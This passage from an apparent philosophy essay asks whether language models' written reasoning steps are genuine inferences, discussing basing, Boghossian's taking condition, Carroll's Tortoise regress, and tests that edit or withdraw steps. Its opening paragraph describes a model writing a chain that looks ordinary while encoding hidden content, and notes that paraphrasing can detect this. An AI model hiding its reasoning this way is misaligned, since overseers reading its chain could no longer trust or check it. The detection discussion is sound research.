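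A model could therefore write a chain that reads as ordinary reasoning while its later passes use the words as a code for something else. The model would need the chain, so cutting it would ruin the answer. Changing a sentence might also change the answer, but not to the one the new sentence implies. Rewording the chain while keeping its meaning would probably damage the answer too, so researchers can use rewording to look for such codes. A model could also use numbers with their normal meaning and only the sentences around them as code, so a reader who checked every sum would find nothing wrong.

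## Is dependence on a needed step the kind that inferring requires?

Suppose that a written step passes the tests in the previous section, so the model can't reach the answer without it, and changing what the step states changes the answer to match. Whether the model has inferred its answer still depends on what inferring is. Some philosophers think that inferring requires only the right kind of causal link between states with content. A machine is most likely to count as inferring on these accounts, because they don't require thinkers to reflect on their reasons.

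### Believing something for a reason

A person can have a good reason for a belief and still hold it for a bad one. A juror might hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty, ignore it, and believe he is guilty because she dislikes his face. Philosophers say that she does not base her belief on the evidence. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, holds that a person has inferential knowledge only if she believes the conclusion for a good reason, so the juror lacks it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, treats inference as one way of basing a belief. A belief that the sky is blue can rest directly on how the sky looks, whereas an inferred belief rests on other beliefs.

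The evidence did not cause the juror's belief, which suggests that basing is a kind of causing. But one belief can cause another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* repeats an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

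Every causal account of basing has to exclude such chains. Otherwise anything that helped cause a belief, even a glitch in the brain, would count as a reason for it. The example also shows that a step can be needed without being a premise. The man would not have believed that his leg hurt if he had not believed that he saw Sylvia, so the belief about Sylvia was necessary on that occasion. An experimenter who could only delete beliefs and watch what happened would have mistaken it for a premise.

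Blake-Turner reports that causal theorists have begun to appeal to dispositions to solve the problem. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional alternative to the causal account. On this alternative, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. If the man learns that the woman was Sylvia's twin, he will stop believing that he saw Sylvia, but he will still believe that his leg hurts. Someone could test a model similarly by telling it, after it has written line 4 of a solution, that line 3 was wrong. If line 4 rested on line 3, the model should revise line 4.

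McCain (2012) relies on an interventionist theory of causation. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other influences fixed, would change the second. Researchers intervene in a similar way when they edit a chain of thought. McCain also wants to handle overdetermination, in which a belief has two causes and either would have been enough. This might happen when a model could work out "lead" silently but also writes out the steps. Deleting the steps would not change its answer, even if it had used them.

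### Rules built into a mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, describe the right kind of link in more detail. They call it a bare inferential transition. A move from one mental state to another is a transition of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does.
2. The mind has a built-in rule of the form "if a state is put together like this, produce one put together like that", and the two states fit the rule because of how their parts are arranged.
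3. No other factor is responsible for the move.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has a correct division into parts, which include "often yellow" but not "nas a". A picture of a banana has no correct division, because any piece cut from it shows part of the scene.

A built-in rule might take a thinker from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and from "Rex is a small dog" to "Rex is a dog", since it depends only on the arrangement of adjective and noun. The thinker does not have to represent the rule, because applying a represented rule would require a further inference, which would need another rule, and so on without end. The rule describes what the mind does when nothing interferes. Poor memory or a brain injury can block the transition, perhaps often, but wishing the conclusion were false cannot.

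The rule must also be logical, meaning that it ignores subject matter. A mind that always moved from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" might be following a built-in rule, but it would not be inferring. To infer that an apple is colored from the fact that it is red, a person must also think that red things are colored. Otherwise, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue, the transition is just an association.

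An association can link the same two thoughts that an inference links. Someone who eats a banana every morning may come to think "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" whenever she thinks about tomorrow's banana. If she learned that bananas were really red, she would stop inferring that they were yellow, but the association would fade only after she had repeatedly encountered each idea without the other.

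Psychologists have found signs of rule-following even in thought that is fast and unconscious. In a 2012 experiment, people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" and were then shown p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process. Showing them q instead did not make p easier to process, although a simple association between the two ideas in the sentence should have worked in both directions.

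Studies of harsh initiations support the same conclusion. People who suffer to join a group tend to like it more, whereas associating the group with suffering should make them like it less. The usual explanation is that they believe they are not stupid and that they would have been stupid to suffer for anything less than an excellent group, so they infer that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, as we would expect if they lack the first of these beliefs.

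### Accounts that ask for less

Millière and Buckner describe a more inclusive kind of account, which Buckner defended in earlier work. It tries to set minimum requirements for inference and is meant to cover animals without language. An animal might compare a new situation with familiar ones, using something more like a map than a sentence, and follow a rule of thumb that suits its surroundings. A language model infers in this sense only if general procedures that are sensitive to structure guide the changes in its vectors; triggering a memorized response is not enough.

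Siegel argues that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, and that people often don't know what they are responding to. Someone waiting at a post office might conclude from the clerk's tone of voice, expressions and way of handling packages that she is kind, without being able to name any of these features. How well the conclusion is supported still depends on what those features were. Siegel contrasts this kind of response with other ways one thought can lead to another, but doesn't define it. Each of those other ways has a possible counterpart in a chain of thought.

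| Way of moving between thoughts | Siegel's example | Possible counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental jogging | After searching for a passport, a person comes to believe it is lost, but not in response to the search | The next line would be the same whatever the last one stated |
| Rhythm and rhyme | A thought about sixteen people leads to one about sixteen days | The model repeats the format of the last line |
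| Association | A darkening sky brings lightbulbs to mind | "Euler" makes "76" likely, whatever the sentence says about him |
| Narrative | Someone imagines switching on the sky, then remembers a burned-out bulb | The model writes what usually comes next in a worked solution |
| Attention | Believing that pelicans are nearby helps someone notice one | A step sends the model back to part of the question, and the answer comes from there |

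*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) disputes the assumption that inference and association are sharply distinct, and defends a more permissive use of "inference" that goes back more than a century. If the paper is right, some written steps may be inferences only to a degree.

### One line about five cups

In the earlier example of five cups, line 3 gives the order E B D C A. The next instruction is to move the first cup to the end, and line 4 gives the order B D C A E.

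#### Does line 3 represent anything for the model?

Readers can see what line 3 means, but the model might not use it with that meaning. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for a state to represent something. First, the state must reliably carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must be able to be wrong about the thing. Most theories explain how it can be wrong by appealing to the function that evolution or training gave it.

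Line 3 carries information if the model usually gets the order right. The model uses that information if changing the line makes later lines change to match. Whether a false line counts as a mistake depends on how the model was trained. If it learned from correct worked solutions, its training favored lines that state the true order, so a false line is a mistake. If its training rewarded only final answers, it favored any lines that helped the model reach them, and a private code would have worked as well.

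Researchers can test the same conditions on a model's vectors. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Simple programs could read the state of the board from its vectors. When researchers changed the vectors so that one square appeared to hold a different piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work found that the model tracked the board with a large collection of local, sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. A model could track the order of five cups with a similar collection of rules, and its line 3 would still pass both tests.

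#### Does the move to line 4 depend on how line 3 is put together?

Line 3 has parts when it is written as five letters, and the instruction applies to them by position. But the vocabulary could instead contain 120 symbols, one for each possible order. The model would then write a single symbol with no written parts and look up the next one in a table. The theorems about written steps apply equally to both versions, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses a table of this kind. So a step can be needed in principle even if the move to the next line isn't a bare inferential transition. The vector for a single symbol might still have parts that encode the five positions, but the proof doesn't require this.

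Even with five letters, it is unclear whether "move the first to the end" counts as a logical rule. It applies whatever the letters stand for, but it isn't a rule about "if" or "not". By analogy with the red apple, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably require the model to represent a further premise, that moving the first cup of any order to the end gives a certain new order. On the Buckner account, the model doesn't need that premise, only a procedure that works for orders in general.

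#### Would it work for new contents?

The table of single moves for five cups is small enough for a model to memorize. To test whether it has, an experimenter could replace the letters with a teapot, a ladder, a stamp, a violin and a brick. A procedure that depends on position should still work, but a table of memorized letter strings would not help. The experimenter could also announce that "first" will now mean "last". A model that follows the stated instruction should change its next line without retraining. If it did, that would also be some evidence against the view of Gottlieb and colleagues that only something like conditioning changes a model's transitions.

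Millière and Buckner report a similar result for variables. In 2025 Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs that pass values along, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b, and asked for the value of one variable. The model began with shallow rules of thumb and later learned a general method. It used its vectors as a kind of addressable memory, and attention moved information between them regardless of the particular names or values. Millière and Buckner think this approximates a bare inferential transition, but they leave open whether the vectors are discursive and whether the method is robust enough to count as a built-in rule.

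The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is less clear. Some contain a general circuit for syllogisms, but other parts of the network can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. The rule may not be built in, since stored information can stop it. Or the override may be what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a performance error, in which one system interrupts another. People also accept invalid syllogisms more often when the conclusions are believable, so an occasional override can't be enough to rule out inference.

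#### Whose states are they?

On Smithies's account, a thinker can infer without representing that the premises support the conclusion, but the premises and conclusion must be states of the thinker herself, not of a subsystem. He suggests that this may mean she can bring them to consciousness. Moore (2023) likewise argues that basing relates mental states and can't be a brain process. Figures on paper affect a person's reasoning through the beliefs she forms when she reads them. If a model has nothing like beliefs, its written lines could have the right structure without giving it a reason for anything.

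### What a need for steps rules out

If a model needs its steps, some alternatives to inference become much less likely. A model that fails whenever it has to answer immediately probably did not have the answer before it started writing, though the models in Cox and colleagues' study often did on easier questions. It also had no second, silent route to the answer, so overdetermination is less of a worry. And if the steps are needed in principle, mental jogging can't explain the whole chain, because lines that ignored all earlier results would be no better than dots, which can't support a long serial computation.

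A model that needs the steps is also unlikely to have memorized the answer, since it could usually give a memorized answer straight away. For the cups, there are too many possible questions to memorize anyway. A list of 20 instructions, each any one of the 120 rearrangements, has $120^{20}$ possible versions, or about $4 \times 10^{41}$, and almost none of them can have appeared in any training text.

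For a single factual question, writing might instead help the model retrieve a stored answer. Gao's question about Euler and the cube may be online with a full solution. A model might fail to retrieve "lead" from the question alone but retrieve it after writing the first sentence of that solution. It would need the sentence in practice, but only as a person might need the first line of a song to remember the second.

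### Needed steps that work in the wrong way

A closer parallel to the spilled tea would be a model that tries to solve a problem by a method that won't work and writes an odd intermediate result. In its training text, results like this often came just before a writer started again. The model therefore writes "Wait", switches to a different method and gets the right answer without using the odd result. If an experimenter deletes that result, the model continues with the bad method and fails. The answer depended on the odd result, but the result wasn't a premise, just as the sight of Sylvia wasn't.

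The tests in the previous section would detect this case. Replacing the odd result with an equally odd one would lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't depend on the result's content.

A second case would pass those tests. Suppose a prompt describes a long series of overtakings among five runners and includes the facts that Ann wears red and Bob wears blue. The model has to name the color the leader is wearing at the end. Keeping track of the runners is as hard as keeping track of the cups, so on a long enough list the model has to write out the order as it goes. Its last step is "Ann is now first", and it answers "red".

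Suppose that the final move works by matching words. Part of the network finds the last name in the final line, looks for the same name in the question and copies the color next to it. If an experimenter changes "Ann" to "Bob", the answer changes to "blue". If the line becomes "The leader is now Ann", the answer is still "red". Both answers are correct. But if the line says "Bob is now first, just ahead of Ann", the model wrongly answers "red" again. It was responding to Ann's name, not to the claim that she was winning. Siegel draws the same distinction when she explains why association is not inference: someone who thinks of lightbulbs at dusk is responding to the concept of darkness, not to the fact that it is getting dark.

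An experimenter can rule out this particular shortcut with more edits, but other shortcuts might survive them. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* offers a more general measure. A model has inferential invariance for a logical rule if

$$P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every pair in which $y$ follows from $x$ by the rule, and if this remains true when someone rewrites $x$ in a way that preserves its logic. Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model continues $x$ with $y$, and $\delta$ measures how imperfect the model is. The word-matching model fails for the rewritten line about Bob and Ann.

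Long chains require a very small $\delta$. If each line has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the model never corrects itself, only about 37 percent of 100-line chains will be right throughout. To get 95 percent of them right, the model can average no more than about one mistake in 2,000 lines. Reliable success on long, new problems is therefore good evidence that the moves between lines are highly regular. But a complete table of memorized moves would be just as regular, so the experimenter would still have to test the model on new contents.

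### The objection that the steps are imitations

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* argues that even good scores on this measure would show only that the model had picked up regularities in its training text, not that it reasons. The paper does call what models do "inference", but in the statistical sense of generalizing from data, which is much weaker than the sense required by premise 5 of the argument.

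Shao and Cheng (2025) make a similar objection in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*. They argue that asking a model to think step by step makes it reproduce the kind of text that surrounds worked solutions. Each line it writes makes certain continuations more likely, and these are often correct because the solutions in the training text were. Shao and Cheng compare the model to a robot arm that copies a welder's movements without understanding metal.

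They list five marks of true reasoning: combining known ideas in new ways, handling abstract symbols, understanding causes, keeping to logic, and generalizing to problems with a new structure. They offer no experiments, and they say their table comparing models with true reasoners is hypothetical. The list also seems too demanding as a test of inference. Working out the order of five cups requires no understanding of causes beyond the instructions, and much of mathematics requires none. Their main example is a model that can add three-digit numbers by imitating how people carry digits. It would fail in a radically different number system that it had never seen, but so would a person until someone explained the system.

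Experiments on small models give the objection more support. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to transform strings of letters, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and to write out their steps. The models did well on problems like those in their training but badly on new combinations of transformations and on strings of new lengths. They often wrote fluent steps that led to wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning is a mirage that disappears outside the range of the training data.

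These results are a problem for the claim that written steps always follow general rules, but they do not show that written steps never do. Wu's model learned a method that worked for any names and values. Huang and colleagues' model at first failed on long lists of rearrangements but could handle them after further training on its own solutions. Whether a small network learns a general rule seems to depend heavily on how it is trained. The accounts of inference above also require only that a model can apply a familiar rule to new contents, which it might do even if it fails on unfamiliar rules.

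A model may also have to infer in order to imitate, whereas the objection treats the two as alternatives. To imitate a worked solution to a new list of 20 shuffles, a model must write the correct order 20 times. The training text contains solutions to almost no such lists, so something in the model has to work out each order. Developers first train models to predict tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude that models do nothing else, because a training goal doesn't fully describe what the trained system does.

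Kempt and Lavie accept that models imitate but argue that this can still be reasoning, since children learn to reason largely by copying others and adults use many methods whose principles they have never understood. They also point out that newer models learn from more than human examples, because developers reward them for answers that a program can verify. They concede that the resulting reasoning is brittle, because models lack common sense and one wrong step can spoil every step after it.

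They also consider whether the written steps just put into words symbol manipulation that has already happened inside the network. They see little reason to believe this about current models. The theorems provide another argument against it for long serial problems, because the model wouldn't need to write the steps if it could complete the whole process before writing anything.

Kempt and Lavie's reply is less useful to someone who thinks that inferring requires basing. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, which they say can be purely behavioral. By that definition, the model that copied the color next to Ann's name was reasoning whenever it got the answer right. They can therefore accept written steps as reasoning without first excluding deviant chains, whereas a defender of premise 5 must exclude them because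 the premise is about how the model reached its conclusion.

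## Does the model take its premises to support its conclusion?

On the accounts in the previous section, a thinker can infer without having any view about whether her premises support her conclusion. Boghossian disagrees, arguing that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the taking condition. If he is right, a model could need a written step and respond to what the step states without making an inference.

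Boghossian adapted the condition from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgment because we are "cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". But people also infer from false beliefs, and they infer badly, so Boghossian requires only that the person think her premises are true and support the conclusion. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, points out that people also infer from suppositions, and extends the definition to conclusions that they accept only for the sake of argument.

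### Why inferring might require taking

The main reason for the condition is that one thought can cause another without being a premise for it, even when the link is direct, unlike the long, roundabout causal chain in the story of the spilled tea. Boghossian gives the example of a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he isn't concluding from his own fun that other people suffer. Boghossian thinks he lacks any sense that the first thought supports the second.

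The condition also helps explain why people are held responsible for their conclusions. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, says that we criticize a person who infers badly for being hasty or biased, whereas misreading someone's face is more like falling for an optical illusion. Valaris thinks the two differ because an inference reflects the person's own view of the evidence. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, builds responsibility into the notion of inference that he thinks matters for knowledge. He excludes machines in a single sentence, because at best we would blame their designers, builders or users. But whom people blame at present doesn't settle what happens inside the machine.

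Two further observations support the condition. First, a mathematician would be disturbed to learn that her premises only made her conclusion likely, but a scientist might not be. The difference seems to lie in the kind of support each took the premises to give. Second, nobody, however reckless, could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Boghossian explains this by saying that nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem without seeing the steps in between, though he allows that a mathematician as gifted as Ramanujan might manage longer jumps than the rest of us.

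### Achilles and the Tortoise

On the simplest reading of the condition, taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows what goes wrong if this belief becomes another premise.

1. Achilles has two claims from Euclid's geometry in his notebook. A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He wants the Tortoise to accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other.
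2. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept this as well, so they write down C: if A and B are true, Z must be true.
3. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, and asks why it must accept Z. Achilles replies that Z follows from the three of them. The Tortoise points out that this is another claim, which someone might fail to see.
4. They write down D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D and still does not accept Z, so they add E.
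5. Some months later Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count they have reached step 1,001, with several million to come.

If $\Gamma_n$ is the list of premises after $n$ additions, the Tortoise's demand produces

$$\Gamma_{n+1} = \Gamma_n \cup \{\text{if everything in } \Gamma_n \text{ is true, then } Z\}.$$

A and B already entail Z, so the added premises never make the argument stronger. The Tortoise still has not inferred Z from the premises, and adding more premises cannot replace that inference. Similarly, if taking the premises to support the conclusion were itself a premise, a thinker would need a second taking to get from the enlarged list to the conclusion, then a third, and so on.

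We could try to avoid this by treating the belief about support as background to the inference rather than as a premise. Boghossian objects that a premise differs from background only because the conclusion rests on it, and that we have yet to explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on a premise.

Wright argues that the problem returns even if taking is some other kind of state. If the state's content is general, for example that any conclusion of a certain form follows from premises of a certain form, the thinker has to infer that this case has the right form. If the content is specific to these premises and this conclusion, the thinker can't already have a separate state for every case, because people can draw any number of new inferences. They must derive the state from something general, which is again an inference.

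### Four ways to stop the regress

#### Following a rule

Boghossian's first solution is that taking premises to support a conclusion consists in following a rule. Someone whose rule is to answer every email at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply. Similarly, someone who follows the rule modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", treats those premises as a reason for the conclusion. This also explains why people can apply the rule to subjects they know almost nothing about.

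It is hard to explain how a rule guides anyone. The email writer knows the rule, notices that an email has arrived and infers that she should reply. If every inference involves following a rule, and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody can begin to infer. Boghossian therefore treats following a rule as something that we cannot analyze any further. But then his account no longer explains how following a rule differs from merely conforming to it, so it gives an experimenter nothing to look for in a model.

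By 2018 Boghossian thought the regress had a solution. He suggests that some takings come from intuition, so the thinker doesn't have to infer them. A taking can also guide her without an inference, as when a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left simply hits one. In quick, everyday inferences the taking is tacit, like a practiced user's grasp of how to unlock a phone.

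Valaris objects to the appeal to intuition with the case of Tom, who believes that a demon marks people for death with spots on the face. Tom sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of a fatal disease, so they do support his conclusion, but Tom isn't justified in taking them to support it. Valaris thinks that taking has to be more like a belief, because a belief about support can be irrational in this way, while an intuition that simply strikes someone cannot.

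#### Being disposed to move on

Broome (2012) argues that having a disposition can amount to following a rule, without any further reasoning. According to Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Broome means a disposition to act in a certain way and to have that way of acting seem right. Someone with this disposition implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, and the sense of rightness distinguishes her from someone whose thoughts merely cause one another.

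Boghossian replies that a rule covers infinitely many cases, while a person's dispositions are finite. He also argues that the rule someone follows should explain why she is disposed to draw certain conclusions, and a disposition can't explain itself. *Broome on reasoning and rule-following* finds that Broome's account clarifies the role of rules in reasoning but does not answer the classic problem from Wittgenstein and Kripke. That problem is what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another that gives the same results in every case so far.

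#### Nothing beyond the transition

Wright gives up the taking condition. He proposes that a person infers a conclusion if she accepts the premises and moves to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises. He compares this with ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain the trip completely, and we don't have to add that she regarded them as a good reason. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the idea of a reason.

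She doesn't follow a rule telling her to do what will satisfy her desires, either. If she generally failed to act on her supposed desires and beliefs, we would have no basis for saying she had them. Wright suggests that the basic rules of inference have the same status. If someone seemed to accept that it had rained and that rain makes the streets wet, but regularly concluded that the streets were dry, we would have little reason to think she accepted either premise.

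Wright admits that he has not explained what it is to act for a reason. Habitual fallacies are a further problem for him. Some people regularly reason from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it didn't rain" to "the streets are not wet". They are presumably inferring, but believing the premises does not require anyone to draw that conclusion.

#### A belief about what follows

In *Reasoning and Regress*, Valaris accepts that a reasoner must believe that the premises support the conclusion. The regress depends on the assumption that believing something by reasoning is just having a belief with the right causal history. On that assumption, the belief about support would be one more cause, and something would have to connect it to the conclusion. Valaris rejects the assumption and holds that the belief about support is part of what reasoning consists in.

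In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris describes reasoning as ruling out ways the world could be. Suppose it either rained or didn't, and the streets are either wet or dry, which gives four possibilities. "If it rained, the streets are wet" rules out rain with dry streets, and "it rained" rules out both possibilities without rain. Only rain with wet streets is left. Someone who sees this is thinking about the weather, not about her beliefs or a rule. Valaris compares recognizing a possibility that makes a statement true to picking Barack Obama out of a crowd, which uses one's knowledge of who Obama is but is not an inference from it.

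The account may require too much of some reasoners. In one of Boghossian's examples, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that his friend must be hiding somewhere else. He seems to be reasoning, but it is less clear that he has beliefs about what follows from what. *Reasoning without regress* (2019) argues that all the recent solutions it considers are inadequate, whether they treat taking as a belief or as a different attitude.

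### Drawing a conclusion and calling the inference bad

Suppose someone says, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference." Hlobil argues that an account of inference should explain why this sounds self-defeating, and that the taking condition seems plausible mainly because it explains this. Two beliefs can contradict each other, but an inference is something a person does and doesn't appear to state anything, so it is unclear what the speaker's last words conflict with.

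Hlobil thinks that Boghossian, Broome and Wright all fail this test. Boghossian has to assume that it is irrational to follow a rule one thinks is wrong, and Wright has to assume that it is irrational to act for a reason one thinks is bad. These assumptions raise the same puzzle again, about rules and about action. Broome relies on a sense of rightness, but things can seem right to a perfectly rational person who knows that they are not, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

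Valaris's account gives the most direct explanation, because a belief that the conclusion follows contradicts the judgment that it doesn't. Hlobil thinks this kind of explanation is open to the regress unless someone shows how to avoid it, and offers no account of inference in its place.

### Taking without reflection

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, defends a kind of taking that even animals could have. In an experiment by Josep Call, apes watched an experimenter put food behind a screen, but couldn't see which of two cups it went into. The experimenter then removed the screen and showed that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other one. They had apparently moved from "this cup or that one" and "not this one" to "that one", though they may have used something more like pictures than sentences.

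Melis first considers how the subject would reason in other circumstances. A subject who takes her premises to support her conclusion would not draw it from premises that gave it no reasonable support. She would also give it up if she came to reject a premise and had no other reason for it. Sam, who hates Real Madrid, does not meet the first condition. Sam hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The premise supports the conclusion, since the two teams were playing each other, but Sam would have drawn the same conclusion from almost any premise.

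Melis then suggests that the subject experiences taking as a feeling of being right. In experiments on such feelings, people and animals learn to report whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse. They earn a reward for a right answer and must wait after a wrong one. When the experimenters add a button that skips to the next pattern, subjects use it mainly for borderline patterns, so some sense of their own uncertainty seems to guide them. A feeling like this is not a belief that a conclusion follows, so it doesn't need another taking to support it.

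Melis acknowledges that these feelings are unreliable guides to logic. In studies by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, the feelings tracked how plausible a conclusion was more closely than whether it followed. Hlobil's objection to Broome also seems to apply, because a feeling of rightness can persist after a person has judged the step bad, just as the lines still look unequal. The proposal is more convincing as an account of how a creature might be sensitive to support without thinking about it than as an explanation of what is wrong with calling one's own inference bad.

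### The rule that no chain can write down

A model can do what the Tortoise asks. Before it writes the fourth order of the five cups, it can write that moving the first cup to the end shifts the other four forward by one place, and that line 3 and this rule together imply line 4. A forward pass still has to produce the first letter of line 4 from that text.

Making the written rule more complete does not change this. In the theoretical networks described earlier, the weights contain a table that gives the next order for every combination of order and instruction. Someone could move the whole table into the prompt. In one of its 14,400 rows, for example, E B D C A and "move the first to the end" give B D C A E. The network would then only have to find the matching row and copy the resulting order, but the rule for using the table would still be in the weights. If someone wrote that rule down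 too, the network would still need a way to apply it.

Computer science has a similar result. A universal Turing machine can carry out any program written on its tape, but it needs a built-in table to read the tape. Even if an engineer copied that table onto the tape, the machine would still run from the built-in one.

#### The case that this is what any reasoner does

Carroll's dialogue implies that a person must also, at some point, just draw the conclusion. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the dialogue's lesson to be that learning to infer "is learning to do something". If so, a model's last step can still be an inference even if it follows no written rule. Requiring the model to represent the support for every step before taking it repeats the Tortoise's demand, which no human could meet either.

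Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a thinker implicitly takes its premises to support its conclusion if it applies a built-in rule, even without representing that rule. It then draws the conclusion because the rule is built in, not because the thoughts happen to be linked. Explicit taking also requires the thinker to be disposed to endorse the inference. If training has built such a rule into a network, a single pass through the network could be enough for implicit taking.

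#### The case that it is only a statistical disposition

The opponent can accept Carroll's lesson and deny that it helps the model. The dialogue shows that some moves must be made without a written rule, but not that every such move applies a rule. The depressive, for example, consults no written rule when he goes from fun to suffering, and he isn't applying an unwritten one either.

A model might give "wet" a probability of 98 percent after "It rained last night, and if it rained the streets are wet, so the streets are", and give "lamb" the same probability after "Mary had a little". The network computes both in the same way, using weights that training adjusted to give likely continuations a high probability. On this account, training has given the model a disposition to write "wet" at that point, but nothing that could count as a view about rain and streets.

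Even if a language model uses the same low-level mechanism for reasoning and reciting, that cannot show that the two activities are alike, because human neurons presumably also work in much the same way during both. The better question is whether the network has a rule that its mistakes break, or just a set of tendencies that includes the mistakes.

A mistake can be a performance error, which leaves the underlying rule intact. Suppose a model writes the wrong order in one line out of a hundred. If the mistakes disappear when the program always picks the most probable token, random sampling was interfering with a rule the network had. But if the network gives the wrong order a higher probability whenever cup E comes first, it learned that pattern in training and does not have the general rule.

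Even a perfect record would not settle which rule the network has. Every list a model will ever read fits both the rule "shuffle as instructed" and the rule "shuffle as instructed for a billion lines and then leave the cups alone". This is the problem Wittgenstein and Kripke raised, and it applies to people as well, so an opponent who relies on it has to explain why it should count only against machines.

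#### Written claims about support

Boghossian quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that certain simple robots cannot reason, because they cannot ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another and let the answer guide what they believe. A reasoning model can write "Does this follow?", answer no, and change its earlier line. This comes closer to meeting Pettit's requirement than anything his robots could do. But the question and the answer are further lines of text, like Achilles's C and D, and the model still has to move from them to whatever it writes next.

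The word "therefore" is even weaker evidence that a model takes its premises to support its conclusion. Boghossian points out that a person who draws a conclusion could always put "so" or "therefore" in front of it, and he sees this as a sign that the person tacitly takes the premises to support it. But a model might write such words just because worked solutions contain them. The models in the multiplication experiments did about as well without them.

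### Whether needing a result means treating it as a ground

The theorems about written steps concern what a model must compute, not whether it takes its premises to support its conclusion. A defender might still argue that they are relevant to that question, because a system that must keep consulting its earlier results, as with a long list of shuffles, and works out each new result from their content treats those results as its grounds. On Wright's account, taking them as reasons might just be relying on them in this way.

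The reply is that needing to use a state is different from taking it as support. A calculator needs the digit it carries, but it doesn't take that digit to support its answer. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, discusses a human case that involves the same distinction. Some proofs are too long to keep in mind, so a mathematician has to write down the steps and look back at them. This raises the worry that her conclusion rests partly on her memory and eyesight, and not on pure reasoning. Boghossian follows Tyler Burge, who holds that memory can preserve the earlier steps and make them available without adding a premise.

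The mathematician needs her notes to have the premises available, but that need isn't what makes the premises support her conclusion. Likewise, the theorems show that a model needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, but not that it takes those results to support anything. This doesn't show that the model isn't inferring, though, because a line can be both something the mathematician had to write down and a premise of the next line.

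The example of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests a closer connection between needing the steps and taking the premises to support the conclusion. If Boghossian is right, people need the steps of a proof because they can appreciate support only when each step is small. A model that can reach an answer line by line, but not directly from the question, looks similar. But the reasons for its limit may be quite different. How far a model can get without written steps depends on its layers and its training, and adding layers might let it get further whether or not it appreciates any support.

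An experimenter could test whether the two limits coincide by asking a model to check steps as well as write them. Suppose a model can apply up to four shuffles in a single pass. The experimenter could show it a starting order, some instructions and a proposed result, and ask it to say immediately whether the result follows. If the model writes correct results for four shuffles but can't tell correct ones from incorrect ones, its ability to write them doesn't depend on a general grasp of whether a result follows. If it can check about as many shuffles as it can write, and both limits change together with more training, that would be some evidence that its written steps are short enough for it to appreciate that they follow.

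### What would count as evidence

Melis's condition that a reasoner gives up a conclusion when she rejects a premise is easier to test. Suppose a model has concluded that a town's streets are wet from the premises that it rained there and that rain always wets the streets. A test could withdraw one of these premises, but other changes are worth making too, because the model might become more hesitant after any correction.

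| What the experimenter adds | What someone who took the premises as support should do |
|---|---|
| The report of rain was false | Withhold the conclusion |
| The report of the mayor's birthday was false | Keep it |
| The report of rain was false, but a burst pipe flooded every street | Keep it for the new reason |
| It did rain, but this town has covered streets | Withhold it, although it still rained |

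In the last case, the premise about rain is still true and still in the text, so a model that withholds its conclusion is responding to the fact that the premise no longer supports it.

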